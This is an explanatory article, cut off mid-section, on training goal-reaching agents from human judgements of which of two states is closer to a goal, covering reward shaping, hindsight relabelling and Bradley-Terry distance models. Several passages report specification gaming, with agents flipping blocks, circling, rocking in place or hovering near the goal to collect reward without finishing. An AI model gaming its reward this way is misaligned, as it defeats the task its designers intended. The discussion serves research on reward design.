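# Asking people which of two states is closer to the goal: strengths, error rates and the effect of wrong answers on reinforcement learning

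## How an agent learns to reach a goal, and where human judgement enters

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a score for the result, and shifts its behaviour towards whatever scored well. Engineers use it to train robots, game players and language models. The score usually comes from a formula written in advance, but it can also come from people. One of the simplest ways to get it from people is to show them two situations that the program has reached and ask which is closer to the goal. Answering takes one click and requires no knowledge of robotics. How useful the answers are, and how much harm the wrong ones do, depends on how the program uses them.

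### Four rooms

A floor plan with four rooms is an old toy problem in reinforcement learning. *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999) drew it as a grid in which every room had two doorways. *Breadcrumbs to the Goal* (Torne, Balsells and colleagues, 2023) used a harder layout. The agent starts in the bottom right room and must reach the top right room, directly above it. A solid wall separates the two, so the agent has to go through the bottom left room and then the top left room, a long route to a goal that is close in a straight line.

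The *agent* is the learning program and any body it controls. A *state* is the situation of the agent and its surroundings at one moment. In the four rooms, the state is a pair of coordinates; for a robot arm, it includes the angle of every joint and the position of every object on the table. An *action* is what the agent does in one time step, which in the four rooms is a short move in one of eight directions or no move. A *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, that picks an action for each state, and learning means changing that rule. An *episode* is one attempt, after which the agent goes back to the start. The *goal* is the state or set of states that the agent should reach, such as any position in the top right room. Many of the policies discussed here also take the goal as an input, so one network can pursue different goals.

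The *reward* is the number that the agent receives after each action. Training does not maximise the next reward but the *return*, which is the sum of all rewards still to come, with later ones shrunk by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Discounting makes a short route worth more than a long one. Sutton and colleagues gave a reward of +1 at the goal and set the discount factor γ to 0.9. In their grid, a third of moves slipped sideways or backwards, but if every move succeeded, a cell ten steps from the goal would be worth about 0.35 and a cell thirty steps away about 0.04.

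### A reward at the goal and nowhere else

For the four rooms, a reward of 1 inside the target room and 0 everywhere else describes the task exactly. Researchers call such a reward *sparse*, and the agent learns almost nothing from it at first.

An untrained agent moves more or less at random, and its early episodes end with a return of 0. An episode that reaches the top left room scores the same as one that never leaves the starting corner, so the scores don't show which attempt was better. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) explains that while every score is identical, there is no meaningful gradient, that is, no direction in which to adjust the policy. When Torne and colleagues ran PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, on the four rooms with a sparse reward, the agent started about 1.6 units from the goal and finished 1.45 units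 away on average.

The problem gets worse very quickly as tasks grow. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) illustrated this with a row of switches. The agent flips one switch per move and receives a penalty of 1 at every step until the row matches a target pattern. A standard algorithm solved the task with up to 13 switches. With more than 40 switches, there are over a trillion possible patterns, and an agent will in practice never reach the target by chance.

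Even after an agent first reaches the goal, it learns the value of only nearby states, because value estimates spread backwards from the goal. Sutton and colleagues showed this in a planning calculation with full knowledge of the grid. The region of correctly valued cells grew by one cell per pass, and after two passes most of the floor still had a value of zero. Learning these values is harder for an agent without a map.

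Sparse rewards can still work, though. In *Self-Supervised Goal-Reaching Results in Multi-Agent Cooperation and Exploration* (2025), teams of agents received +1 in the goal state and 0 otherwise, and the paper's method still beat an algorithm designed for sparse rewards. The paper attributes this partly to how well the method explores. That fits the four rooms, where the reward describes the task well but random search never finds the goal.

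### Paying for partial progress

The obvious fix is to reward the agent for getting closer to the goal, which is called *reward shaping*. Suppose the designer of the four rooms gives a position a higher score the closer it is to the goal in a straight line. The agent soon moves up to the top wall of its starting room, where the score is highest within that room, and stays there. The doorway is further from the goal, so moving towards it lowers the score. A position that scores better than everything around it but isn't the best overall is called a *local optimum*.

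A distance measured along the route around the walls avoids this trap. Torne and colleagues also ran PPO with a distance-based reward, and in the four rooms the agent ended 0.05 units from the goal. Their distance seems to follow the route, since the centres of neighbouring rooms are only about 0.5 apart while the start is 1.6 from the goal. But whoever writes such a reward must already know the route. In a block-stacking task, a similarly simple reward left the agent at a final distance of 6.6, against 6.7 with the sparse reward. Torne and colleagues did not tune these rewards, so the results reflect a sensible first attempt, and an expert with a few weeks could surely do better.

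Andrychowicz and colleagues had a similar experience with a simulated robot arm that had to push a box, slide a puck, or lift a box to a point in the air. They tried penalising the remaining distance and rewarding each reduction in distance, but no version solved any of the three tasks. They suggest two reasons: a distance score differs a good deal from the measure of success, which is whether the object ends up near the target, and it penalises clumsy early attempts. In some runs the arm learned not to touch the box at all.

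Shaping can also lead an agent to earn high rewards without doing the task. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) collects examples of this problem. In one, the designers wanted a red block on top of a blue one and rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face, and the agent flipped the red block over instead of stacking it. In another, a boat-racing agent was rewarded for hitting green blocks along the course and went round in circles hitting the same ones.

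In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved that one form of shaping never changes which policy is best. It gives every state a number Φ, called the potential, and adds a bonus of γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) at each step. Ignoring discounting, an agent that goes in a circle returns to the potential it started with and gains nothing. Any other form of bonus can change the best policy in some tasks. The theorem does not guarantee that an agent will find the best policy quickly. For example, a potential based on straight-line distance would still draw an agent early in training to the wrong side of the wall.

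Even experts often write rewards that favour behaviour they did not intend. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, surveyed 24 reinforcement learning experts, and 92% had designed their latest reward by trial and error. They then asked 30 experts to write a reward for a small grid world in which an agent must drink before it can eat and should spend as little time hungry as possible. In 53% of cases, the best policy under the expert's reward was not the one the expert intended. The experts tended to score each move by how good it looked, but the algorithm adds up the scores over the whole episode, so a small reward that the agent can collect at every step may add up to more than the reward for the task itself.

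Language models now write many of these reward functions, often better than people do, but a policy can still score highly without behaving as intended. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) examined 67 learned policies for a simulated humanoid whose task was to walk or crawl. Nine of them earned more than 75% of the benchmark's own reward, and raters judged all nine unnatural. Two scripted policies scored about as well, one by hopping backwards and the other by rocking in place. There were only two raters, both of them authors, but a robot rocking in place is clearly not walking or crawling.

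### Learning from the places it did reach

Another remedy keeps the sparse reward but has the agent learn more from each failure. Suppose the agent sets out for the top right room and makes three moves. It goes left from the middle of its room (A) to a spot near the doorway (B), left again into the doorway (C), and left once more into the bottom left room (D). The episode ends there with no reward because the agent didn't reach the top right room, but the same moves would have been a perfect attempt at reaching D.

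*Hindsight relabelling* stores the trip a second time with D as the goal. The last move now earns a reward, and the agent has an example of getting from A to D. The intermediate stops can serve as goals too. The move left from A led to B, C and D, the move from B led to C and D, and the move from C led to D, so three moves yield six examples. Some methods feed these examples to an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm. Torne and colleagues skip the reward at this stage and train the policy by imitation, so that it learns to output "left" when given state A and goal D.

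Relabelling can produce large gains. In the experiments of Andrychowicz and colleagues, the learning algorithm solved none of the three robot-arm tasks without relabelling and nearly mastered all three with it. In the switch problem, relabelling raised the limit from 13 switches to at least 50. In the four rooms, however, relabelling alone left the agent 1.15 units from the goal on average, and results varied widely between runs.

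### Searching too little and searching too much

The reason is a lack of *exploration*, the behaviour that brings an agent to states it has not seen before. Relabelling teaches an agent to reach places where it has already been, and this agent has never been in the top right room. Given that room as a goal, the policy network can only extrapolate from shorter trips, in which the agent usually had to move up to reach a higher target. So the agent moves up, hits the wall nearest the goal and pushes against it. It stores the episode in memory, relabelled as an example of how to reach the wall. More such training makes the agent better at reaching the wall but no more likely to find the doorway.

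Torne and colleagues illustrated this failure with a larger floor of nine rooms, where the agent started in the middle room and the goal was in the room above. The agent's practice at reaching the lower corner rooms did not help it reach the goal, and it went straight into the wall.

One can instead push the agent outwards, by giving it a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states or by sending it back to the least visited places and letting it wander from there. This stops the agent from fixating on the wall, but an agent that seeks only novelty treats every unvisited corner alike, so it searches the dead ends of the starting room as thoroughly as the doorway. That is workable in the four rooms, where a method of this type ended 0.13 units from the goal on average. On the nine-room floor it also reached the goal, but only after going through all the other rooms. With a robot arm and several loose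 objects, there are far too many possible arrangements to search this way. Andrychowicz and colleagues tried a novelty bonus on their three arm tasks, and it made some progress on sliding the puck and none on the other two. Such a bonus is also added to the reward, and *Search Inspired Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that it can bias what the agent finally learns.

Neither kind of agent has information about which direction leads to the goal. A person can see from a glance at the floor plan that an agent in the top left room is nearly there, while an agent against the wall below the goal still has the whole route to travel.

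### Two uses for a person's answer

The established way to use such judgements is *preference-based reinforcement learning*. People choose the better of two pieces of behaviour, and a model learned from their choices replaces the written reward. Abdelkareem, Shehata and Karray (2024), in *Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish comparisons of actions, of states, and of trajectories (stretches of behaviour from start to finish), with trajectories the most common. In each case a statistical model of choice turns the answers into numbers. The method is attractive because nobody has to write a formula for progress that the person answering, the *annotator*, can recognise on sight.

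A reward both determines which behaviour is best and guides the agent's search for it, as Torne and colleagues point out. Human answers can serve both purposes or only the second. If they serve both, the function learned from them is a *reward model*, and the agent trains to maximise its output. If they only guide the search, the function is a *goal selector*, which picks a promising state from those the agent has already visited. The agent returns to that state and explores from there, while its policy learns by hindsight relabelling. HuGE, the method Torne and colleagues built, uses a goal selector.

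The difference matters most when the answers are wrong. Suppose the annotators misread the floor plan and repeatedly say that a spot against the top wall of the starting room is closer to the goal than the doorway. An agent that maximises a reward model built on those answers learns to stand at the wall, and further training makes it stand there more reliably. An agent with a goal selector will also waste many episodes at the wall, but its policy learns from relabelled trips, which correctly record where each move led even when the annotators are wrong. Torne and colleagues conclude that learning still converges on the best policy when the answers are wrong or missing. However, the agent's random exploration must eventually take it through the doorway, which could take impractically long in a large enough building.

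## What the annotator is asked, and how the question differs from similar ones

In a *state comparison*, the annotator is shown two states that the agent has visited and a goal, and is asked which state is closer to the goal. The annotator can answer "first", "second" or "I don't know". The program stores each "first" or "second" as one *label*, along with the two states and the goal. An "I don't know" produces no label. The label records which state is closer but not by how much, so it is the same whether the closer state is one step ahead or has almost reached the goal.

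The question has to include the goal because the right answer can change with it. Balsells, Torne and colleagues (2023), in *Autonomous Robotic Reinforcement Learning with Asynchronous Human Feedback*, put such questions to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs. Their method, GEAR, trains a robot without anyone carrying it back to the start after each attempt, so the robot alternates between heading for the goal and heading back to its starting point. When it turns back, the right answer for the same two states along the way changes from the one farther from the start to the one nearer to it.

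### Two pictures of a kitchen

Torne and colleagues used state comparisons to teach a simulated robot arm a kitchen task. They told volunteers that the robot had to open a slider on the right, the microwave, and a hinged cabinet on the left. The volunteers watched a video of a successful run and went through a couple of examples. They then saw 30 pairs of images on a phone or computer, and for each pair clicked "left", "right" or "I don't know". They could stop early.

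The wording was somewhat ambiguous. Torne and colleagues asked which image was "closer to achieving the task", but then told volunteers to click according to which image was "better". A cautious volunteer might prefer an image with the arm well clear of the furniture, even if the arm is nearer the handle in the other image. The instructions also numbered the three subtasks without stating that the order mattered, and the right answer for some pairs depends on the order.

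Torne and colleagues also describe a layout with one state in blue, the other in red and the goal in green, plus a grey button for skipping the pair. If the annotator doesn't answer within 30 seconds, the program drops the current batch of questions and continues training.

### Similar questions

Several other formats can use the same pictures but ask for a different judgement:

| Format | What the annotator sees | A question about the four rooms |
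|---|---|---|
| State comparison | Two states and a goal | In which picture is the agent closer to the top right room? |
| Action comparison | One state and two actions | From this doorway, is it better to move left or up? |
| Clip comparison | Two short clips | In which clip does the agent behave better? |
| Rating | One state | From 0 to 10, how close is the agent? |
| Success label | One state | Is the agent in the top right room? |
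| Best of many | Several states | In which of these eleven pictures is the agent closest? |

Action comparisons are easy to mistake for state comparisons because some researchers call them "state-wise". *Fusing Rewards and Preferences in Reinforcement Learning* (Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues, 2025) uses "state-wise feedback" to mean that the annotator looks at one state and picks the better of two actions. *From Dueling Bandits to Episodic MDPs* (Tsuchiya, Ito and Luo, 2026) uses the term in much the same way. Its example is a recommendation page that shows a user two items and records which one the user clicks. The choice of items can influence what the user wants next, so asking the question can change the situation. In a state comparison, the annotator compares two situations that have already happened, often in different episodes, so the question alters neither.

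Comparing two chatbot replies to the same prompt is also an action comparison, because under the usual convention, which Khorasani and colleagues follow, the prompt is the state and the reply is the action.

Abdelkareem and colleagues consider action comparisons harder for the annotator, who may have to foresee where each action will lead. When comparing states, the annotator doesn't need to know what a particular motor command does, but still has to judge how much of the task remains.

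A clip comparison concerns behaviour over a stretch of time. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues gave contractors a one- or two-sentence description of the task and then showed them pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long. The contractors could prefer one clip, call the two equally good, or mark them as impossible to compare. The program counted a tie as half a vote for each clip and discarded only the incomparable pairs. HuGE has a single button for ties and incomparable pairs, so it discards both, although a tie is informative because it means the two states are about equally far from the goal.

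Comparing clips and comparing states can also lead to opposite answers. Suppose one clip shows the agent hurrying through the first doorway of the four rooms, and another shows it standing still in the top left room. The agent that stands still is closer to the goal throughout, but an annotator asked for the better clip may well choose the one where the agent is making progress. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that their annotators' answers are harder to interpret because the two clips generally start from different states.

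When each clip was cut to a single frame, the agent did much worse on simulated robotics tasks with the same number of comparisons. The labels in this test came from a program that read the true reward, so the drop cannot be explained by people misreading still pictures. Each answer about clips covers more of the agent's behaviour than an answer about single frames, but longer clips were less useful per frame than short ones.

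An annotator giving a rating or a success label judges one state at a time. A state comparison can rank two failures, which a success label cannot do because it is the sparse reward supplied by a person.

### Picking the best of many

The question most similar to the state comparison asks the annotator to choose from more than two states. Hartikainen, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamical Distance Learning for Semi-Supervised and Unsupervised Skill Discovery*, used it to train a real robot hand with nine joints to turn a valve by 180 degrees. At each query, the operator saw 11 images: the final state of each of the last ten episodes, and the goal from the previous query. The operator typed the number of the image closest to the desired result, and that image became the robot's new goal. Because the old goal was among the options, the operator could keep it if all ten episodes had ended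 in worse states.

With ten picks from the annotator, all made in the first four hours of an eight-hour run, the robot hand learned about as well as one trained on a carefully shaped reward. A method that learned from examples of success did similarly well, but it needed 20 images of the finished task, so someone had to physically arrange the scene and photograph it.

The picks give the agent a goal but no distances, which it learns from its own experience. For any two states in the same episode, it counts the steps between them and trains a neural network to predict that count. Hartikainen and colleagues call the expected count the *dynamical distance*. The reward is the negative of the distance to the current goal, so it rises as the agent gets closer. HuGE instead estimates distance from people's labels. In dynamical distance learning, a bad pick sends the agent to the wrong place until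 a later pick corrects it, but does not directly distort the agent's distance estimates.

Picking one of 11 images implies ten state comparisons, since the annotator chose that image over each of the others, but it leaves the remaining 45 pairs undecided. In simulated locomotion tasks, where a program made the choices, 100 picks from five states each gave better results than 750 clip comparisons on most of the robots. However, the two methods differed in their learning algorithms as well as in the format of the question.

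### Pairs of board positions

Game programs learned from this kind of label long before robots did. In the late 1980s, Tesauro trained a neural network on pairs of backgammon positions (*Connectionist Learning of Expert Preferences by Comparison Training*). An earlier network had learned to score each move. The new one received two positions that the player could move to and learned to output 1 if the first was better and 0 if the second was.

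Tesauro obtained comparisons without asking anyone to compare pairs. He recorded 400 games in which he played both sides, and each move implied that the position he chose was better than all the alternatives, typically about 20. He preferred this to scoring positions because experts in many fields choose between options without scoring them. Against Gammontool, a commercial program, the comparison networks won 64% of games and the scoring networks won 59%, though the comparison networks were much smaller.

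In *Two Kinds of Training Information for Evaluation Function Learning*, Utgoff and Clouse (1991) called such techniques "state preference" methods and counted Arthur Samuel's 1960s checkers program among them. They argued that a program choosing its next move needs to know only which state is better, and that a function that ranks states correctly should be easier to find than one that gives each state exactly the right value. They tested this on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks from one peg to another. A program that learned from state preferences solved the five-disk version in the fewest possible moves after 31 queries to an expert, which was an exhaustive search for the best move. A program that learned only from its own estimates of the remaining distance never learned to solve that version optimally. Because the expert was always right, the experiment shows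 the value of state preferences when every answer is correct.

In these games, the player could reach all the options from the same starting position, so choosing a position amounted to choosing a move. In HuGE and GEAR, the annotator may have to compare any two states the agent has visited. The games also differ in what makes a state preferable. In the Towers of Hanoi, the preferable state has fewer moves left, while in backgammon it offers a better chance of winning. A backgammon player who is ahead in the race may still be in a dangerous position.

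### What "closer" can mean

For a robot, "closer" could mean fewer steps remaining, a higher chance of success, or a greater resemblance to the goal. For most pairs of states, all three meanings lead to the same answer.

Hartikainen and colleagues give an example in which the state with fewer steps remaining has the lower chance of success. An agent can take a short path, on which the last move sometimes drops it into a dead end, or a longer path that always works. A state one step from the goal on the short path is less likely to lead to success than a state two steps away on the longer path. Dynamical distance is still shorter from the risky state, however often the last move fails, because it is measured only over trips that reach the goal.

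The discounted return depends on both the distance to the goal and the chance of reaching it. With a reward of 1 on arrival and a discount factor of 0.9, the safe state is worth 0.9 and the risky state is worth its chance of success. The risky state is therefore better only if the last move succeeds more than 90% of the time.

Balsells and colleagues say that they mean closeness in dynamical distance. They distinguish it from *reachability*, which is whether the robot can get to a state from its current one with its current skills. People judge closeness, and a statistical model estimates reachability from how often the two states appear together in the robot's past data. This division makes sense because an annotator can see that a state is nearly finished but can't know what the robot has learned so far. It also suggests that "steps remaining" has to mean the steps a competent agent would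 need, since an untrained one might wander for hours from a position next to the goal.

For the agent stuck against the wall below the goal in the four rooms, "closer" has to mean fewer steps remaining, because its state looks almost like the goal even though the wall blocks its way. A floor plan shows everything the annotator needs to trace the route, but a photograph from the robot's own camera might not.

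An agent can also learn such distances without people. Hartikainen and colleagues tested their method in an S-shaped maze, and the learned distances followed the walls closely. However, training episodes began at random points throughout the maze. An agent that always starts in the same room has no data from beyond the doorways it has not yet found, and a person's answer helps most there.

**The second subtask done before the first.** Suppose one image shows the kitchen with the microwave open and the slider closed, and the other shows everything closed. A volunteer would probably choose the open microwave, since one of the three subtasks is done. Torne and colleagues also ran experiments with a simulated annotator, a program that answers from a known score. For the kitchen, that score credits the subtasks only in order. Until the slider is open, it depends on how near the arm is to the slider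 and how far the slider still has to move, so the open microwave adds nothing to the score. If the arm is still beside the microwave, the simulated annotator may even choose the untouched kitchen.

The right answer depends on the goal. If the goal is a kitchen with all three things open, the volunteer is right, because fewer steps remain. If the robot must open them in order, opening the microwave early may be no progress at all. Even a picture of the finished kitchen shows only which doors are open, not the order in which the robot opened them. Whoever writes the instructions has to specify whether the order matters.

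Torne and colleagues also taught a real robot to draw the letter U on an erasable board, with 12 time steps per attempt. The robot could not erase anything until the attempt was over, so every wrong stroke stayed. Suppose an annotator compares a nearly complete U that has one stray line with a blank board at the start of an attempt. The U looks far more like the target, but if the goal is a clean U, the robot can no longer reach it from there, and the number of steps remaining is infinite. The blank board is closer to the goal, so "closer" has to mean having a higher chance of success.

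If the goal includes any drawing that a person would accept as a U, the answer reverses. Torne and colleagues measured success roughly this way, asking two people to score the finished drawings from 0 to 10. An annotator can see the stray line in a picture but has to be told that it is permanent. The picture also doesn't show how many of the 12 steps are left, and a perfect half of a U is worth little if the robot has none left.

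Two images can show a puck at the same place on a table when it is gliding towards the target in one and away from it in the other. These are different states, because a state includes speed and direction whenever they affect what happens next. The state in which the puck is gliding towards the target has the better chance of success, but comparing how much each image resembles the goal cannot distinguish the two.

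No annotator can answer this from still images, and a guess will be wrong half the time. The right response is "I don't know", while "equally good" would teach the program that the puck's direction doesn't matter. A short clip or an arrow showing the puck's velocity would solve the problem. Christiano and colleagues faced a similar problem with Atari games and gave their reward model four consecutive frames at a time. The simulated tasks in HuGE mostly avoid it, since their states consist of positions and joint angles without speeds, and a block or a cabinet door generally stays where the robot leaves it.

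## From answers to an estimate of distance

A label records which of two states is closer to the goal, but a program that has to choose among thousands of visited states needs a number for each one. Researchers therefore train a neural network that takes a state s and a goal g and outputs an estimated distance d(s, g), where a smaller d means the state is closer to the goal. Training adjusts the network so that its distances fit the labels as well as possible.

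### The Bradley-Terry model

Annotators disagree with each other and sometimes with themselves, so the program needs a rule that connects distances to the probability of each answer. HuGE, GEAR and most related methods use the Bradley-Terry model, published in 1952. The model gives each option a positive strength, and the probability that people choose an option is its share of the total strength. For example, people would choose an option of strength 3 over one of strength 1 three times out of four on average.

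For states, the strength is exp(−d), which is always positive and shrinks as the distance grows. If the estimated distances of two states are d₁ and d₂, the chance that an annotator calls state 2 closer is

P(state 2) = exp(−d₂) / (exp(−d₁) + exp(−d₂)) = 1 / (1 + exp(d₂ − d₁))

The chance that a person picks state 2 as closer depends only on the gap between the two distances. It is 0.5 when there is no gap, and 0.73, 0.88 or 0.95 when state 2 is closer by 1, 2 or 3 units.

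The *loss* for one label is −log of the probability the model gave to the recorded answer. The loss is 0.31 for an answer with a probability of 0.73 and 1.31 for one with a probability of 0.27. Minimising the total loss finds the distances that make the recorded answers most likely.

Suppose the current estimates are d₁ = 2 and d₂ = 1, so the model's probability that the annotator picks state 2 is 0.73. If the annotator does pick state 2, the gradient of the loss with respect to each distance has size 1 − 0.73 = 0.27, so training raises d₁ and lowers d₂ by 0.27 times the step size. With a step size of 0.1, the estimates become 2.027 and 0.973. If the annotator picks state 1, the factor is 0.73 and the estimates move towards each other, to 1.927 and 1.073. The unexpected answer changes the estimates almost three times as much, regardless of whether the estimates or the annotator were wrong.

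If annotators pick state 2 in 73 of every 100 cases, the two movements cancel (73 × 0.27 = 27 × 0.73) and the gap stays at 1. A tie, counted as half a vote for each state, moves the two estimates closer together by a factor of 0.23.

This example treats d₁ and d₂ as independent numbers. In practice, the same network produces both, so a label also shifts the estimates for similar states, including ones that no annotator has seen. In a simulated test, Torne and colleagues needed about half as many labels with a trained goal selector as when they sent the agent straight to the states the annotator had picked.

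The sign is easy to get wrong when implementing this. Torne and colleagues print their training objective with exp(f) where the formula above has exp(−d), which gives preferred states larger values of f. Yet they describe f as a distance, and their rule for choosing where to explore favours states with a small f. As printed, the two formulas would send the robot to the states people judged farthest from the goal. HuGE did learn its tasks, so presumably only the printed formula is wrong. Balsells and colleagues print the distance form, which is the one to copy, although the second term of their loss is missing its logarithm.

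The same strengths work for more than two states. The Plackett-Luce model treats a ranking as a series of choices, first of the closest state, then of the closest of those left, and so on. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026) applied this model to rankings of images by a vision-language model, a program that takes both pictures and text. Reward models trained on the rankings were as effective for teaching simulated robot tasks as those trained on pairs.

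### What the labels leave open

The labels determine the order of the states, as far as the annotators agree on one, but not where zero is. Adding 10 to every distance leaves every gap and every probability unchanged, so the goal's own estimated distance may be 10 or −3 instead of 0. Each comparison also concerns a single goal, so the added constant can differ between goals. A state with an estimated distance of 3 from one goal is therefore not necessarily closer to it than a state with an estimated distance of 5 is to another goal.

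The spacing between states comes from the assumed response model. A gap of 1 means that 73% of answers should favour the closer state. It does not correspond to a fixed number of steps or centimetres. Suppose two positions of a robot arm are twenty steps apart but look much alike, and only 60% of annotators pick the closer one. The fitted gap is then 0.4. Another pair may be only one step apart, but if a cabinet door is visibly shut in one picture and ajar in the other, 99% of annotators may pick correctly, which gives a gap of 4.6.

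When the answers agree perfectly, the gap has no right size, because widening it always lowers the loss a little further. Its final size therefore depends on when training stops and on how the network generalises. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) shows why this can matter. An agent can choose between a certain 0 and a gamble with equal chances of losing 10 and winning a prize. The gamble is worth taking only if the prize exceeds 10. A person who never errs will rank the prize above 0 and 0 above the loss, whether the prize is 9 or 11, so the answers cannot show whether the agent should gamble. The example concerns one-step clips, but the argument also applies to states. Some inconsistency in the answers is therefore useful, provided that people err in the way the model assumes. Otherwise, the order of the states may be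 right but the spacing wrong.

### Comparisons from a demonstration

People can also supply comparisons without answering questions. If someone steers the robot to the goal and every step brings it closer, each later state in the recording is closer to the goal than each earlier one. A 50-step demonstration of this kind has 51 states, which form 51 × 50 / 2 = 1,275 pairs with known answers.

Torne and colleagues trained the goal selector on such pairs before the robot began practising, and trained an initial policy to imitate the same recordings. In simulation, five imperfect demonstrations greatly reduced the number of steps the agent needed to learn. Five demonstrations of 50 steps each would yield 6,375 pairs, more than twice the 2,678 labels the team collected from 109 volunteers for the kitchen task.

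The 1,275 pairs from one recording carry much less information than 1,275 separate answers, because the 50 pairs of neighbouring states already imply all the others. The pairs also cover only the route the demonstrator took, so they don't show whether a state off that route is close to the goal or unable to reach it.

The pairs are based on the assumption that the distance to the goal always falls, but Torne and colleagues claim only that it typically does. A roundabout route does not in itself violate this assumption. In the four rooms, a demonstrator first has to move away from the top right room, but the number of steps remaining falls throughout.

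A wrong turn in a demonstration distorts the estimate. Suppose the demonstrator reaches a doorway, wanders into a dead-end corner, and comes back to the same doorway. Each state in the corner is labelled closer to the goal than the doorway on the first visit, but farther than the doorway on the second. These labels cancel out, so the estimate puts the corner about level with the doorway, although it is several steps farther from the goal. A pause of ten steps adds 55 pairs of nearly identical pictures, each labelled as progress. If the recording continues after the task is done, while the arm withdraws, the withdrawn arm counts as the closest state. Mistakes that the robot can't undo are worse. If the demonstrator draws a stray line on a board and the robot can't erase it, every later picture still counts as closer to a clean drawing, even though the robot can no longer produce one.

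### Why a distance is not a reward

The learned distance resembles a *value function*, which estimates the whole return still to come from a state, more than a reward, which scores a single step. If an agent receives a reward of −1 for every step until it reaches the goal, with no discounting, the value of a state is minus the number of steps remaining. Balsells and colleagues ask people to judge closeness because it is hard to estimate without the optimal value function, which nobody has before the task is solved.

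A theory of how people choose between clips leads to the same conclusion. In *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, Marklund and Van Roy (2024) assume that a person judges a clip by adding the reward collected during it to their own estimate of the reward that will follow its last state. A single state is a clip of zero steps with no collected reward, so a choice between two states depends only on the person's estimates of what will follow them.

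That estimate depends on what the person believes about the world. In an example from Marklund and Van Roy, an agent on a grid is looking for treasure, and the annotator favours the left edge because they wrongly believe that leaving the grid on the left brings the agent back on the right. With clips, Marklund and Van Roy can separate the wish for treasure from the mistaken belief, because the two enter the score as different terms. With single states, the score has only one term, so the mistake becomes part of the distance.

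They also give the example of chess, where a player usually prefers a position in which the opponent has lost the queen, but only because it makes winning more likely. A program rewarded at every move while the opponent has no queen would have no incentive to finish the game.

The same thing can happen to a robot. Suppose a program converts the distance into a closeness score between 0 and 1 and pays it as a reward at every step. A robot arm is holding a block just beside its target, where the closeness is 0.9. Putting the block down on the target earns 1 and ends the episode. With a discount factor of 0.95, hovering there forever earns

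0.9 + 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.95² × 0.9 + … = 0.9 / (1 − 0.95) = 18

The arm earns more by hovering than by finishing. Finishing earns 1, while just two steps of hovering earn 1.755, and finishing at once beats hovering forever only if the discount factor is below 0.1. Every label behind this reward may still be correct, since the annotators ranked the finished task above the hovering arm and the finished task does get the higher score.

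Subtracting 1 from every score solves the problem in this case. Hovering now earns −0.1 per step, or −2 in total, and finishing earns 0. But the labels don't determine this constant, so they can't show whether a learned reward will make the agent finish or hover. Knox and colleagues found the same flaw in reward models trained on clips of equal length. In their grid world example, the reward is −1 per step until the agent reaches the goal. Changing it to +1 per step makes avoiding the goal forever the best policy, yet the predicted answers to every comparison stay the same. In their experiments with episodes that end at the goal, reward models learned under the usual assumptions did extremely badly without a correction. Subtracting too much is also dangerous if an episode can end in failure, because a quick crash may then earn more than a long trip to the goal.

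A common remedy is to run every episode for the same number of steps and keep giving the reward after the robot has finished. Knox and colleagues suspect that this practice became standard partly because of the problem with the constant. In the block example, an arm that finishes and stays there would receive 1 / (1 − 0.95) = 20, compared with 18 for hovering, so finishing is now better, but only by about a tenth.

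### What people judge when they compare clips

Researchers also disagree about what reward models learn from clip comparisons. The usual assumption is that people prefer the clip with the larger *partial return*, the sum of rewards within it. Knox and colleagues give a counterexample in which every step has a reward of −1 and each clip lasts two steps. In one clip the agent walks towards the goal, and in the other it walks away. Both have a partial return of −2, but almost anyone would prefer the first.

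One proposal is that people respond to *regret*, which measures how far the actions in a clip fall short of the best ones. The clip that heads for the goal has a regret of 0. The other clip has a regret of 4, because the agent spends two steps moving away from the goal and needs two more to get back. The *advantage* of an action is the same measure for a single step with the sign reversed, so it is 0 for the best action and negative for any worse one.

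In a test of this, workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk learned a delivery game with rewards in dollars and then compared short clips of it. The final data set had 1,812 answers from 50 people. The average loss was 0.69 for pure guessing, 0.62 for partial return and 0.57 for regret. When the difference in partial return was held constant, the values of the first and last states still influenced the answers. Regret predicts these people's choices somewhat better than partial return does, but most of the uncertainty remains.

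A follow-up, *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023), showed that a program that treats regret-based answers as evidence of reward learns the advantage, and that an exact advantage works well as a reward. Suppose the task gives a reward of 1 on completion, and waiting one step beside the target reduces the arm's return from 1 to 0.95. Waiting then has an advantage of −0.05 and putting the block down has an advantage of 0, so an arm rewarded with the advantage finishes the task. Mistaking a distance for a reward is more harmful, because the closeness score beside the target is high whatever the arm does there.

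A learned advantage is only approximate, and the constant is still arbitrary. If the agent can return to where it started with a positive total, it will repeat that loop forever. Knox and colleagues ran 1,080 tests on small grids, comparing an agent that maximised the learned function as a reward with one that took the highest-scoring action. The two performed differently in 75 tests. The sign of the best loop's total and whether the task called for finishing together predicted which agent did better in 73 of those.

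Others have objected that the regret model assumes annotators know too much. Marklund and Van Roy point out that it works only if the annotator's beliefs about the world are correct. When the annotator thinks the grid wraps around, a program that assumes regret concludes that they want the agent at the left edge. *SP3O* (2026) objects that annotators would have to know or estimate the advantage. It proposes a model between partial return and regret that requires them to understand only how situations develop under the policy they are judging.

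Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, instead tried to change how people answer. Training people to judge by partial return or by regret made their answers closely fit the corresponding preference model, although the training did not always carry over to a new task. Rewording the question also helped, but only for some models and settings. If wording can change what people judge, "closer to the goal" and "better" are not interchangeable in instructions for comparing states.

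### Three uses of the estimate

The estimate can be used as a reward, which the agent maximises. This needs only labels, but it can lead to hovering even if all the labels are right.

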